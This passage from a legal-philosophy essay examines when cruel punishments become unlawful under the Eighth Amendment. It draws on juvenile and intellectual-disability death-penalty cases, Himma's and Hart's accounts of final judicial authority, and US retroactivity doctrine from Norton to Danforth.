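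In real borderline cases, the standard is often vague and some of the facts are unknown. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how courts should assess a prisoner with several IQ scores. Its decision in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) forbids states to execute people with intellectual disabilities, and Alabama's definition of intellectual disability includes an IQ of 70 or below. Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a murder in 1997, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Because of measurement error, the 72 could reflect a true score from 69 to 75. The trial court called his "a close case", then found him intellectually disabled after examining how he coped with everyday life.

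A perfect test would have removed the doubt about Smith's true score, but it would not have shown that disability begins at 70, because people chose that number. *Atkins* also left states largely free to define disability, so the same man might be safe from execution in one state and not in another, even if executing him would be equally cruel in both.

Legislatures and courts often replace a vague standard with a precise line. Christa Pike was 18 and her boyfriend, Tadaryl Shipp, was 17 when they took part in a murder in Knoxville, Tennessee, in January 1995. Mint's *‘Two Christas,’ science of culpability* reports that Pike received a death sentence and Shipp a life sentence. The New Republic's *How the Supreme Court Caused a Botched Execution in Tennessee* reports that Shipp's age ruled out a death sentence and that Pike survived two lethal injections in September 2026. At the time of their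 trials, the Supreme Court still allowed states to execute people for crimes committed at 17, so the age limit that protected Shipp came from Tennessee law.

No plausible theory of cruelty makes it cruel to execute Shipp but not Pike merely because Pike had turned 18. When the Supreme Court later adopted the same age limit for the whole country, it accepted that people do not become mature on that birthday, but wrote that "a line must be drawn". An inclusive positivist can say that executing someone for a crime committed at 16 was unlawful before the ruling. But she should admit that the Court created the exact line, and that the ruling may have been new law for someone who committed a crime a few days before turning 18.

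### How "evolving standards" became a test

The Court's best-known account of how the Eighth Amendment changes comes from *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), a case about loss of citizenship. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the nine justices, said that the clause must draw its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of ...". On one reading, the clause forbids whatever society has come to regard as indecent, so the law changes when opinion changes. On another, it forbids what is really cruel, and a maturing society gradually gets better at recognising cruelty, so opinion is evidence of what the law has required all along.

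Later majorities turned the phrase into a test with an objective and a subjective part, as JURIST explains in *Hamm v. Smith* (2025). The justices look mainly at how many state legislatures have rejected the punishment for the objective part, and ask whether they themselves think it excessive for the subjective part. Ryan argues that the justices count legislatures to appear neutral while covertly relying on their own views about cruelty. She also argues that the count measures how unusual a punishment is, and that the clause forbids only punishments that are both cruel and unusual.

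The Court applied the test to young offenders in *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989). Kevin Stanford had committed murder at 17. Heath Wilkins, whose case the Court decided together with Stanford's, had committed murder at 16. Of the 37 states that had the death penalty, 12 refused to impose it for crimes committed at 17, and 15 refused for crimes committed at 16. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, found no national consensus against executing people for crimes committed at either age and upheld both death sentences.

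In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), decided the same day as *Stanford*, the Court allowed the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. By the time the Court overruled *Penry* in *Atkins* in 2002, 18 states with the death penalty exempted them. The *Atkins* majority treated those exemptions as the main evidence of a national consensus and added its own judgment that such executions would do little for deterrence or retribution.

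In *Roper v. Simmons*, on 1 March 2005, the Court forbade executions for crimes committed before the age of 18. Christopher Simmons had committed murder in Missouri at 17, and the Missouri Supreme Court had already set aside his death sentence despite *Stanford*. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, counted 30 states that barred the practice, including 12 with no death penalty and 18 that had it but exempted juveniles. He then gave the majority's own reasons, which were that adolescents are less mature than adults, more easily led and less settled in character, so even a terrible crime is weaker evidence that the offender is permanently depraved.

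How much had changed depends on whether one counts the states without the death penalty. Among states with the death penalty, the share that exempted 17-year-olds rose from 12 of 37 (32 per cent) to 18 of 38 (47 per cent), which is still a minority. If one includes the states without it, as Kennedy did, the share rose from about half of all states to 60 per cent. Five states had abandoned the juvenile death penalty since *Stanford*, the last two in 2004.

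### When did these executions become unlawful?

Scalia, in dissent, mocked the majority for announcing that the Constitution's meaning had changed in fifteen years and "not, mind you, that this Court's decision 15 years ago was wrong". He also thought it absurd to find a national consensus when fewer than half the states with the death penalty exempted young offenders.

Between *Stanford* and *Roper*, states executed 19 people for crimes they committed before turning 18. Oklahoma executed the last of them, Scott Hain, in April 2003 for murders he committed at 17. Whether his execution was already unlawful depends on which theory of law one accepts and how one reads the clause.

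| Date when the practice became unlawful | Reading of "cruel" | Theory that yields the date | Hain's execution in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause took effect: 1791, or 1868 for the states | A fixed moral property that these executions always had | Inclusive positivism, if officials treat cruelty itself as the test | Unlawful |
| An undated point between 1989 and 2005 | Whatever society's present standards condemn | Inclusive positivism, if officials treat those standards as the test | Unlawful if the change came before April 2003 |
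| 1 March 2005 | Any reading that needs a court to settle how the word applies | Exclusive positivism and Kelsen | Lawful |
| Never | Only what people counted as cruel in 1791 | Any theory, if the law fixes that reading | Lawful |

The middle date seems odd because nobody can name the day. If the count of states alone decided the matter, a historian could name it once the law specified how many states were enough. A threshold of a bare majority of all the states would put the change soon after 1989, while a majority of the states with the death penalty had still not been reached by 2005. The justices never specified a threshold, so more research into state law would not supply the date. With a threshold, even an exclusive positivist could have accepted a date before *Roper*, since counting statutes requires no moral argument. But an exclusive positivist would still have to explain how a Wyoming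 statute could displace *Stanford*, which was itself a source of law.

The subjective part of the test implies a much earlier date. Adolescents were no more mature in 1989 than in 2005, and probably no more mature in 1791. If their immaturity is what makes executing them cruel, *Stanford* was wrong when it was decided. Kennedy came close to saying this. He wrote that the evidence of consensus had changed since 1989, but he also rejected the view of Scalia and three other justices in *Stanford* that the Court should not apply its own judgment. So Scalia's complaint is fair about Kennedy's reliance on consensus, but not about his reliance on the Court's own judgment.

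On Ryan's reading, the clause forbids only punishments that are both cruel and unusual. Executing someone for a crime committed at 16 may always have been cruel, but it became unusual only when enough states gave it up. It would then have become unlawful sometime between 1989 and 2005, even though its cruelty had not changed. This explains a date in that range better than the idea that cruelty itself depends on how many states allow a punishment, though it leaves open how rare a punishment must be to count as unusual.

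Whether a punishment is cruel can also depend on circumstances that change. If a punishment is cruel when it causes more suffering than any legitimate purpose needs, the death penalty may have been easier to defend in 1791, when few places had prisons that could hold a dangerous person for life. Once such prisons existed, the same punishment could be cruel by the same standard. Someone who believes moral truth is fixed can therefore accept that some punishments became unlawful long after 1791. They would have become unlawful when the circumstances changed, even if courts recognized this only later.

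Dworkin's view doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. He thought that whether the clause's abstract principle gave a young offender a right depended on the rest of the legal record. In 1791 the common law allowed the execution of people well under 18, and there were no decisions like *Weems* or *Trop* to support a different view. By 1989 the Court had decided both cases. Dworkin could therefore reasonably have said that *Stanford* was mistaken when the Court decided it, without claiming that the right had existed since 1791.

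Holmes would have asked how likely the Court was to forbid the execution of young offenders. *Atkins* made such a ruling considerably more likely, because the majority had just relied on the same number of states for a closely similar exemption. A good lawyer would therefore have been more confident of a ruling like *Roper* in 2003 than in 2001. But the Court was closely divided, and it is hard to pick a day when the prediction became strong enough to count as a duty.

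In *Abstract Clauses and the Descriptive Limits of Originalism*, Silvio Vinceti thinks that changes like these defeat formal accounts of the Constitution altogether. He considers the accounts of Dworkin and of Robert Bork, a judge who held that the Constitution keeps its original meaning until someone amends it. On Bork's view, a new application of "cruel" ought to require an amendment, yet nobody has used or even considered one for this purpose. On Dworkin's view, the clause's reach can change so easily that it is unclear why the founders made the Constitution hard to amend. Vinceti also discusses comparing "cruel" to words such as "now", which keep their meaning while what they refer to changes, but he doubts that this would help a lawyer. He concludes that the clause changes informally and that the law on such questions is sometimes indeterminate.

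That conclusion suits *Roper* fairly well, since several dates are defensible and the legal materials don't settle which is right. It is less convincing as a general claim. Someone who accepts the fixed moral reading and thinks the executions plainly cruel can give a definite date, and the existence of rival readings does not prove this one wrong.

### The test since 2019

The Supreme Court has not formally abandoned the evolving-standards test, but it has largely stopped using it. In *Hamm*, Alabama attacked both *Atkins* and the wider framework behind it, which the state called a "dubious methodology", according to SCOTUSblog. The Court dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without deciding it, which left *Atkins* in force and Smith's death sentence set aside. Justice Clarence Thomas alone called for overruling *Atkins*. He listed six decisions since 2019 in which he said the Court had interpreted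 the Eighth Amendment without the test. He would read the amendment to ban only cruel methods of punishment that had fallen out of use by the founding, such as disembowelling.

Thomas was writing in dissent, but critics of the change describe it similarly. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck writes that since Kennedy retired the Court has moved to a "more static, 1791-oriented conception" of the clause. His *257. Public Executions and the Eighth Amendment* (2026) considers a plan by Secretary Pete Hegseth to live-stream the military's execution of Nidal Hasan, the Fort Hood gunman. He thinks that not long ago a majority of the justices would probably have found this incompatible with evolving standards, because American society has moved away from public executions, but that history would count for much less today.

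Courts already decide challenges to methods of execution without counting how many states allow or forbid the method. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama execute Jeffery Lee immediately with nitrogen gas, as Utah Public Radio reports in *Supreme Court prohibits Alabama from using nitrogen gas for execution* (2026). An appeals court had found that the gas posed a substantial risk of severe pain beyond death itself. Lee also had to propose another method, and he suggested a firing squad. States had already used nitrogen in at least eight executions. The justices gave no reasons, so their order left open whether those executions had been cruel.

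Some states are trying to move the standards in the other direction. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) the Court barred the death penalty for raping a child when the victim survives. Florida in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024 passed laws intended to make the Court reconsider (Rogers 2026, *Supreme Court protected child rapists from execution. Two states said no*). A Missouri judge has argued that evolving standards may now permit the penalty (Vega 2026, *Judge tests ‘evolving standards of decency’ doctrine*). Enough such laws could make the punishment lawful again if the clause follows present opinion, but if it refers to what is really cruel, they could show at most that the justices were mistaken in 2008.

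Medical knowledge can also change, even if morality and public opinion do not. On 4 November 2026 the Court heard the case of Dexter Johnson, a Texas prisoner who says that new diagnostic standards allow him to prove a disability he could not have proved earlier. Wilburn reports in *Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson presses Texas over efforts to block* that the state's lawyer distinguished new medical standards from a new constitutional rule and said that a disability claim concerns the prisoner's condition at the time of the crime. If the new standards diagnose the same condition more accurately, Johnson may have been disabled all along but unable to prove it. If doctors have changed the definition of disability, it is much less clear that he was already exempt.

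Inclusive positivists think the test for what counts as law is whatever test officials accept, so for them the justices' retreat from evolving standards could itself change the law. If American judges settled on the 1791 reading, a live-streamed execution that would have been unlawful in 2018 could become lawful, even if nobody had amended the Constitution and Americans still thought public executions cruel.

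## What a mistaken final ruling shows

Courts eventually condemned both the strap and the juvenile death penalty. Suppose instead that the prisoners' case had reached the Supreme Court, and that in December 1968 (T3) the justices upheld whipping with proper safeguards, although the strap was in fact cruel. In 1972, Captain Dean whips another prisoner under the Board's rules. In 1978 (T4), the Court admits its mistake and overrules itself. If *Stanford* was wrong when the Court decided it, the executions between *Stanford* and *Roper* are a real example of the same problem.

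The whipping in 1972 divides the theories more sharply than the one in 1966. An exclusive positivist could say of 1966 that the law was unsettled. By 1972 a source had settled it, so he has to say that Dean acted lawfully, however cruel the strap was. Holmes and Kelsen would agree, since every good lawyer expected Dean to win and nobody had annulled the Board's rules. Inclusive positivists seem committed to saying that Dean broke the law even though the highest court in the country said he hadn't. Dworkin could say that the Court misjudged the prisoners' rights. But its decision is now part of the record that Hercules must interpret, so the right may be harder to establish in 1972 than in 1966.

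### Himma's argument

Kenneth Himma thinks that a court's power to make binding moral mistakes shows that moral tests do not operate in the legal systems we know. The argument of Himma (2005), in *Final Authority to Bind with Moral Mistakes*, applied to cruelty, goes as follows:

1. A court has final authority over a question if no other body can reverse its answer. It can therefore bind officials with either of two opposite answers.
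2. Officials treat the decisions of such a court as settling what the law is, even when they think a decision morally mistaken.
3. On Hart's theory, the tests of law in a system are the ones its officials actually use.
4. Officials who would accept the court's decision about cruelty whether it was right or wrong are using the decision as their test, not cruelty.
5. Cruelty is therefore not a test of law in that system, and the system is not really inclusive.

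Himma's main evidence for step 2 was *Roe v. Wade*, which was still in force when he wrote. Members of Congress and several justices thought the decision was wrong, but government agencies enforced it and law schools taught it as the law on abortion. He also pointed out that the Supreme Court must have misread the guarantee of equal protection either in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which allowed racial segregation, or in *Brown*. Officials treated each decision as law in its day.

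Step 4 is about what officials would do, so the argument applies even to a court that never makes a mistake. A warden in 1972 might privately think the strap is cruel but never call the Board's rules void while the Supreme Court's decision stands. Himma would say that if most officials are like this warden, they follow a rule about Supreme Court decisions.

Himma thinks American judges, even those on the final court, have a legal duty to look for the best interpretation of the Constitution, with due regard for precedent. He guesses that other officials would not accept a decision the justices openly made by tossing a coin. But he treats this duty as a standard for criticising the court, and a sincere decision that falls short of it is a legal mistake that still makes law.

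Himma allows one exception, which resembles Coleman's society with the infallible Swede. If officials followed a court because they thought it unusually good at recognising cruelty, cruelty could still be their test, and the court would be their way of identifying it. He doubts that American officials see the Supreme Court this way. They fight over appointments because they expect a judge's politics to affect rulings.

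Raz suggested another solution, that officials might refuse to accept an obvious moral mistake. The uncontroversial part of the ban on cruelty would then still be a test of law. Himma replies that the easy part of a moral rule is not a moral rule, because which cases are easy depends on what people agree about. One might answer that a rule against plainly cruel punishments is still a moral rule, since it condemns them for being cruel. But Raz's suggestion could not help with the strap anyway, because judges disagreed about it.

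Himma still accepts that inclusive systems are possible. Officials might, for instance, refuse to recognise any law or ruling that conflicts with the moral rule against theft, which people find fairly easy to apply. But real constitutions use general standards such as fairness, and a system that tested laws and rulings by those standards would need officials who could reliably find the right answer in most hard cases. Himma thinks that if morality is objective, such systems will be very rare, and we could seldom verify that we had found one.

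Himma thinks that if morality were only a society's shared conventions, officials could settle hard moral questions with a well-designed opinion poll, and genuinely inclusive legal systems would be easy to create. He disagrees with Hart, who thought a moral test could bind judges only if morality was objective.

### Hart's scorer

Hart had already considered, in *The Concept of Law*, whether a court's final authority makes the law whatever the court says it is. He imagined a game in which the players keep score by applying a scoring rule themselves, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The appointment does not change the scoring rule. The scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can, and the players can still use it to work out the score before he rules, or to say afterwards that he was wrong.

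Hart contrasted a game that has a scoring rule and a final scorer with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The first game could turn into the second if the scorer kept ignoring the scoring rule and the players put up with it. A few honest mistakes would not have that effect, even though the players have to accept them.

Himma agrees that final authority is not unlimited, and he quotes Hart's remark that the rules binding even a supreme court are "determinate enough at the centre to supply standards of correct judicial decision". But Himma, unlike Hart, holds that these standards guide only the court, whose decision then makes the law. In Hart's game, the rule also applies directly to the players, who can score a point before the scorer has ruled.

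The comparison helps more with the 1966 whipping than with the 1972 one. Once the scorer has ruled, the players may reasonably say that the official score is the score and argue about his mistake after the match. Before he rules, they have only the rule to go on. They would accept any ruling he made, so their willingness to accept it doesn't determine the score. Similarly, Dean could not have worked out whether the strap was lawful from the readiness of officials in 1966 to accept any future Supreme Court decision.

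But Hart's game has a rule that players can usually apply without much argument. Figure skating is closer to the Eighth Amendment. Its judges must assess artistic merit and can do it badly, but it is less obvious that a performance has a correct artistry score before they give one. An exclusive positivist would say the same about the strap. Hart's example shows that a standard can exist apart from final rulings, but not that a disputed moral standard gives an answer before anyone rules.

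### Replies from Kramer and Waluchow

Kramer's chapter for Bustamante and colleagues contains part of an answer, though it does not discuss Himma. A question can have a correct answer even when experts disagree about it, so officials can use a standard and misunderstand what it implies, just as they can think the law doesn't address a question when it does. So if officials use cruelty as their test, it remains their test even if they fail to see that the strap is cruel.

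This deals with officials who accept a ruling because they share the court's mistake. Himma's harder case is the warden who recognises the mistake and follows the ruling anyway. An inclusive positivist can reply that the warden accepts two rules, one that forbids cruel punishments and another that gives effect to final rulings until the court overrules them. The condition for unlawfulness then needs an amendment:

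> A punishment is unlawful under the clause at a given time if and only if the clause is in force and either (a) a final ruling then standing condemns the punishment, or (b) no such ruling deals with it and it is cruel.

On this version, the whipping in 1966 was unlawful and the one in 1972 was lawful. Himma is right that cruelty no longer determines whether a punishment is lawful in every case, because a court could mistakenly condemn a punishment that isn't cruel or uphold one that is. But it still does in every case that no final ruling covers, which is where the moral test matters for Jackson.

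Waluchow separates a law's validity from an official's duty to apply it, which supports a bolder reply. Judges and wardens in 1972 might have had a duty to treat the Board's rules as valid even though the rules were invalid. On this view, the second whipping would be unlawful too. But "unlawful" would then describe conduct that every official in the country had a legal duty to treat as lawful, and it is hard to say what the word adds for them. The word could still matter to a prisoner who asked the Court in 1978 to declare that the whipping had violated his rights.

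In later work, Waluchow also made moral mistakes easier to detect. He argues that judges applying a moral clause should look to their community's "true moral commitments", the convictions people would hold after making their opinions consistent with their deepest beliefs. A court that upheld the strap might have overlooked what Americans' own beliefs about dignity implied. A later court could identify this mistake without claiming special knowledge of objective morality.

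### Can all the officials be wrong?

In *Inclusive Legal Positivism and the Fallibility of Officials*, from the same collection, Ehrenberg attacks Waluchow's position directly. He concedes that Waluchow has a good answer to the complaint that moral tests prevent law from guiding people, since any general rule leaves some cases unclear until an official decides them. He instead bases his attack on the claim that legal validity is a status officials create by accepting certain conditions as enough for it.

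Officials can make mistakes about legal status. Ehrenberg imagines someone making a perfect molecular copy of a banknote, with its own serial number. The copy is counterfeit because the wrong person made it, even if the highest official in the country believes it is real. Ehrenberg argues that officials cannot all be wrong about which conditions are sufficient for legal status, because their acceptance of those conditions creates the status. But they can all be wrong about whether something else is also required. If officials believe that a bill needs the Queen's signature to become law, but regularly treat unsigned bills as law, the signature is not necessary.

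On Waluchow's view, moral tests are requirements of this further kind, since they can only exclude rules. Ehrenberg adds that officials treat a court's decision as sufficient for the validity of its holding until a higher court overturns the decision. The decision therefore prevails over any moral requirement the court gets wrong. If the law later treats the decision as void from the start, it changes the decision's status retroactively.

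Waluchow argued from Canada's Constitution Act, 1982, under which a law inconsistent with the constitution is "of no force or effect". The Act does not make this depend on a judge noticing the inconsistency, and Waluchow wrote that "inconsistencies do not begin to exist only when judges declare that they exist". Ehrenberg accepts that the inconsistency may predate the ruling, but denies that it can invalidate the law until someone with authority declares that the inconsistency exists.

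His argument is strong for 1972, when a Supreme Court decision existed and other officials treated it as enough. It is weaker for 1966. The Board had adopted its rules and prison officials treated them as valid, but the two kinds of positivist disagree about whether adoption was enough if the rules were inconsistent with the Eighth Amendment. The banknote example gives the inclusive positivist some support, because a counterfeit note in someone's wallet is counterfeit before any official has looked at it. Ehrenberg says the position changes if the chief central banker certifies the note, but nobody with comparable authority had certified the strap in 1966.

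Himma has a separate argument that does apply to 1966. He thinks American officials treat a properly enacted federal statute as law until a court rejects it, and one could say the same of the Board's rules. This is the same claim about official practice that Adams made using the example of the segregated schools, and it does not depend on final authority or mistaken rulings. Waluchow can give the same reply to it. Like Adams's argument, it covers only conduct that some rule authorises. The replies therefore allow for a moral test where no court has ruled, but they do not prove that American officials had adopted one.

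### Binding the parties and settling the law

Himma conflates at least two effects of a final ruling. The judgment ends the dispute between the parties, so in the imagined case Jackson could not bring the same claim again. The court's reasons also form a precedent, which lower courts follow in disputes between other people. An official can accept that the judgment is final while denying that the precedent states the law correctly.

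Judges disagree about how far the second effect extends. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court described its interpretation of the Fourteenth Amendment in *Brown* as "the supreme law of the land". According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, the federal appeals judges Oldham and Ho take a much narrower view. On that view, a court that finds a statute unconstitutional holds only that the law may not be applied to the parties before it.

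Himma needs more than the binding force of judgments. If Arkansas officials obeyed a judgment against Jackson but officials elsewhere went on asking whether the strap was cruel, cruelty could still be their test. He can point out that American officials defer to the Court's rulings even in many cases to which they were not parties. But a ruling that upheld the strap would not require anyone to use it. A Tennessee warden could stop using it because he thought the Eighth Amendment forbade it, without disobeying the Court. It would be hard to tell from his conduct whether he regarded the Court's decision or cruelty itself as the test.

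### What happens to conduct between the rulings

If courts cannot change the constitution, a mistaken ruling may leave the law as it was and affect only its enforcement. Mitchell (2018), in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy*, argues for a similar view of American statutes. A court that finds a statute unconstitutional can decline to enforce it and order officials not to enforce it, but it cannot repeal the statute, which remains law until the legislature removes it. Mitchell compares the court to a president who tells prosecutors not to enforce a law, an instruction the next president can withdraw.

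Someone who breaks the statute while the ruling stands therefore risks later prosecution. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court refused to enforce a federal ban on corporations spending their general funds on certain election messages. Mitchell wrote in 2018 that breaking the ban was still a federal crime, though any prosecution would fail. If the Court overruled the decision, the government could prosecute people for spending in the meantime. They might have defences based on time limits, a reasonable mistake about the law or the constitutional guarantee of due process, but no automatic immunity.

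The idea that such statutes survive has some official support. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a minimum wage law for women in the District of Columbia, and in 1937 it abandoned the doctrine behind that decision. Mitchell quotes an Attorney General's opinion from 1937, which concluded that a statute stays on the books even after a court has held it unconstitutional, so Congress did not have to pass the law again. On Mitchell's view, an employer who paid less than the minimum in 1930 broke the law, even though no court would then have enforced it against him.

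In Mitchell's cases, the Court wrongly blocks a valid statute, while in the strap example the imagined Court wrongly approves rules that violate the Constitution. But if a court cannot repeal a statute by refusing to enforce it, it presumably cannot repeal part of the Eighth Amendment by misreading it either. If the amendment, correctly read, forbids the strap, Dean violated it in 1972 as well as in 1966. Mitchell also notes that courts apply a new constitutional interpretation to earlier events, so the 1978 ruling could govern a claim about the 1972 whipping if that claim was still open.

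Another reading of *Marbury* gives the same result for the strap. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Draft of "Severability First Principles" is Now Available* takes the case to mean that a statute makes no law if the Constitution prevents it from doing so. Mitchell would call an unconstitutional statute a law that courts decline to enforce, while on this reading it was never law. On either view, a court that upholds an unconstitutional rule does not make it constitutional.

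Exclusive positivists can accept that courts do not repeal constitutional texts and still reject the conclusion about Dean. Mitchell does not say what makes a reading of "cruel" correct. If social sources have to settle how the word applies, the only one that did so for whipping in 1972 was the decision in Dean's favour. A court in 1978 could change the legal consequences of the whipping, but it would be replacing the earlier answer.

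Official practice also supports Mitchell less than his account of judicial power suggests. He complains that politicians hardly ever threaten to prosecute people for what they do under the protection of a ruling, and that judges and officials generally act as if a rejected statute had disappeared. According to a Jotwell review of his article, everyone from courts to first-year law students believes that such a statute is gone. Mitchell calls this belief a fallacy, but if Hart is right that official practice determines the tests of law, a belief that nearly all officials share and act on may be part of US law. Mitchell could answer that these officials also accept the Constitution's limits on judicial power and have misunderstood what those limits imply. Kramer thinks officials can make collective mistakes of this kind.

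## How constitutional courts date the illegality

A new constitutional ruling nearly always raises questions about the past. Prisoners ask whether it applies to their sentences, taxpayers want refunds, and officials need to know whether what they did under the old rules is still valid. Courts have to answer these questions even if they have no theory of law. Their answers are not reliable evidence of when conduct became unlawful, because courts have other reasons for reopening old cases or leaving them closed. If a court frees a prisoner because of a later ruling, we can't safely infer that his imprisonment was unlawful all along, nor can we infer that it was lawful if the court refuses.

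### How the American rule developed

The classic statement that an unconstitutional act is no law comes from *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), a case about railroad bonds. The Tennessee legislature had set up a board of commissioners to run Shelby County, and the board issued bonds to pay for shares in a railroad. Tennessee's highest court then held that the statute creating the board violated the state constitution. Norton, a bondholder, sued for his money, arguing that the commissioners had at least been officers in practice. He lost because, as Justice Stephen Field reasoned, if the statute was void, there had never been an office for the commissioners to occupy.

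A rule that strict is hard on people who relied on a statute before a court struck it down, and the Supreme Court qualified the rule in 1940. A 1934 federal statute had allowed local public bodies to reduce their debts with a court's approval. In 1936 a federal court approved a plan under the statute for the Chicot County Drainage District in Arkansas to pay its bondholders part of what it owed them. Later that year, in another case, the Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional. Some of the bondholders then sued for the full amount. Under the reasoning in *Norton* they should have won, since a void statute could not have reduced their claims.

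In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank*, the Court ruled against the bondholders because an earlier judgment had already settled their claims, and they could have challenged the statute in those proceedings but had not. That judgment was final whether or not the statute behind it was constitutional. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that a statute's existence before a court rejects it is "an operative fact" with consequences that courts cannot justly ignore, but he did not write that the statute had been valid.

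Until *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), federal courts applied new constitutional rules to old criminal convictions without much discussion. A Louisiana court had convicted Victor Linkletter of burglary in 1959 on evidence from an illegal search, and his appeals had ended before the Supreme Court ruled in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) that state courts must exclude such evidence. Justice Tom Clark, writing for the Court in Linkletter's case, contrasted Blackstone's view that judges discover law with Austin's view that they also make it. He concluded that the Constitution neither requires nor forbids retroactive rulings, and that judges should weigh the purpose of the new rule, how far people had relied on the old one, and the effect on the administration of justice. Excluding evidence was meant to deter the police from illegal searches, and freeing Linkletter could not deter a search they had already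 made.

This approach soon led the Court to treat similar defendants differently. In 1966 it overturned Ernesto Miranda's conviction because the police had questioned him without telling him his rights. A week later it held that the new rule applied only to trials that began after the *Miranda* decision. Miranda had been tried years earlier, yet he benefited from the rule while other defendants whose appeals were open at the same time did not. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected that a court may not announce a new rule in one case and deny it to similar cases on appeal. The Court adopted his view for criminal cases in *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987). A new rule now applies to every conviction that is not yet final, even if the rule breaks sharply with precedent. A conviction becomes final when the ordinary appeals are over and the defendant can no longer ask the Supreme Court to hear the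 case.

*Teague v. Lane* (1989) dealt with final convictions. A prisoner whose appeals have failed can still ask a federal court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to release someone whom the state is holding unlawfully. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, proposed that new rules of criminal procedure should generally not help such prisoners, and a majority soon accepted her approach. She allowed exceptions for "watershed" rules of procedure, which are essential to a fair and accurate trial, and for substantive rules, which put certain conduct or punishments beyond the state's power.

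The US Supreme Court later took the same approach in civil cases as in criminal ones. Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of retired state employees. After the Court struck down a similar Michigan tax in 1989, federal pensioners in Virginia demanded refunds for earlier years. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court held that once it has applied a rule to the parties before it, every court must apply that rule in all open cases, even to events that preceded the ruling. The Court did not order refunds, but left Virginia's courts to choose a remedy that met federal minimum standards.

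The watershed exception never saved anyone. In 2020 the Court ruled that a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. A Louisiana jury had convicted Thedrick Edwards of armed robbery, rape and kidnapping by divided votes, and his conviction was already final. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the Court had not found a single new watershed rule since *Teague*, and he declared the exception dead. The present American rule therefore depends on the state of the prisoner's case and the kind of ruling:

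- If the case is still open, the new ruling applies, whenever the events took place.
- If the conviction is final and the ruling concerns procedure, federal habeas courts give no relief, though a state may choose to.
- If the conviction is final and the ruling puts the conduct or the punishment beyond the state's power, courts that hear such claims must grant relief.

Suppose the Supreme Court itself had ruled the strap unconstitutional in December 1968, while a prisoner's suit over a 1966 whipping was still open. Under *Harper*, the trial court would have to apply the new decision to that whipping. Whether a captain would personally have to pay damages is a separate question that depends largely on what he could have foreseen.

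### A violation that no court remedied

In 1996 a Minnesota jury convicted Stephen Danforth of sexually abusing a six-year-old child. The jury watched a recorded interview with the child, who did not testify. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but precedent at the time allowed a court to admit such a recording if it seemed reliable enough. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), after Danforth's conviction had become final. In 2006 Minnesota's highest court held that, under *Teague*, *Crawford* did not apply to convictions that were already final, and that state courts could not give a decision broader retroactive effect than *Teague* required. The next year, in another case, the Supreme Court confirmed that *Crawford* did not apply retroactively in federal habeas cases.

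In *Danforth v. Minnesota* (2008), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Minnesota's courts were free to apply *Crawford* to old convictions. Justice John Paul Stevens called the word "retroactivity" misleading because it suggests that the right did not exist before the Court announced the new rule. The source of the rule is the Constitution itself, he wrote, so "the underlying right necessarily pre-exists our articulation of the new rule". On his account, when the Court refuses to apply a ruling to an old conviction, it decides only that a violation will go without a remedy in federal habeas courts. He suggested that it might make more sense to speak of the "redressability" of violations. When the case returned to Minnesota, the state's supreme court chose to follow *Teague*, so Danforth got no new trial even though the use of the tape may have violated his rights.

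Stevens also pointed out that whether a trial violated the Constitution cannot depend on how long the appeals took. Juries might have convicted two men in 2002 on the same kind of recording. If one man's appeals ended in 2003 and the other's were still open when the Court decided *Crawford*, only the second could rely on the new rule, but it would be absurd to say that only his trial was unconstitutional.

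This argument shows that finality does not determine whether there was a violation, but it leaves two possibilities. Either both trials violated a right that already existed, or neither did, and the second man benefits from new law because his case happened to be open. An exclusive positivist could accept the second possibility and still think the rule in *Griffith* is a fair way to treat people whose cases are open at the same time.

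Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in *Danforth*, described retroactivity as a choice between old law and new law. Everyone accepted that the Court could deny prisoners like Danforth the benefit of *Crawford*, so courts had to choose which law governed their cases. Roberts considered that choice a question of federal law, on which states had to follow the Supreme Court. He called it startling that one state could execute a prisoner while another freed someone with an identical federal claim. The majority replied that states are separate sovereigns and may provide more generous remedies than federal courts.

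If Roberts was right, the old law still governed Danforth's trial, and Minnesota may have had no violation to remedy. The majority therefore could not rely only on the traditional phrase about finding law. It allowed Minnesota to treat the admission of the tape as a breach of the federal Constitution, which makes sense only if the breach happened at the trial.

FindLaw's copy of the decision also includes an even firmer statement by Justice Antonin Scalia, from a 1990 case about an Arkansas tax on trucks. The Supreme Court had held a similar tax unconstitutional in 1987, and truckers wanted their earlier payments back. Scalia thought the 1987 decision was mistaken, but he denied that it could apply only to the future. He wrote that a court that holds a statute unconstitutional announces that the Constitution forbids it, and that "the Constitution does not change from year to year". On his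 reasoning, either the tax was already unconstitutional before the ruling, or the ruling was wrong.

*Danforth* is weaker evidence about the word "cruel" because the Court in *Crawford* had relied heavily on the history of the right to confront witnesses, including the common law as it stood when Americans adopted the Sixth Amendment. An exclusive positivist can accept that such a right existed before the ruling, because historians could in principle have identified it without moral argument. Testing the theories requires a case in which the new rule rests on a moral judgment.

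### Punishments beyond the state's power

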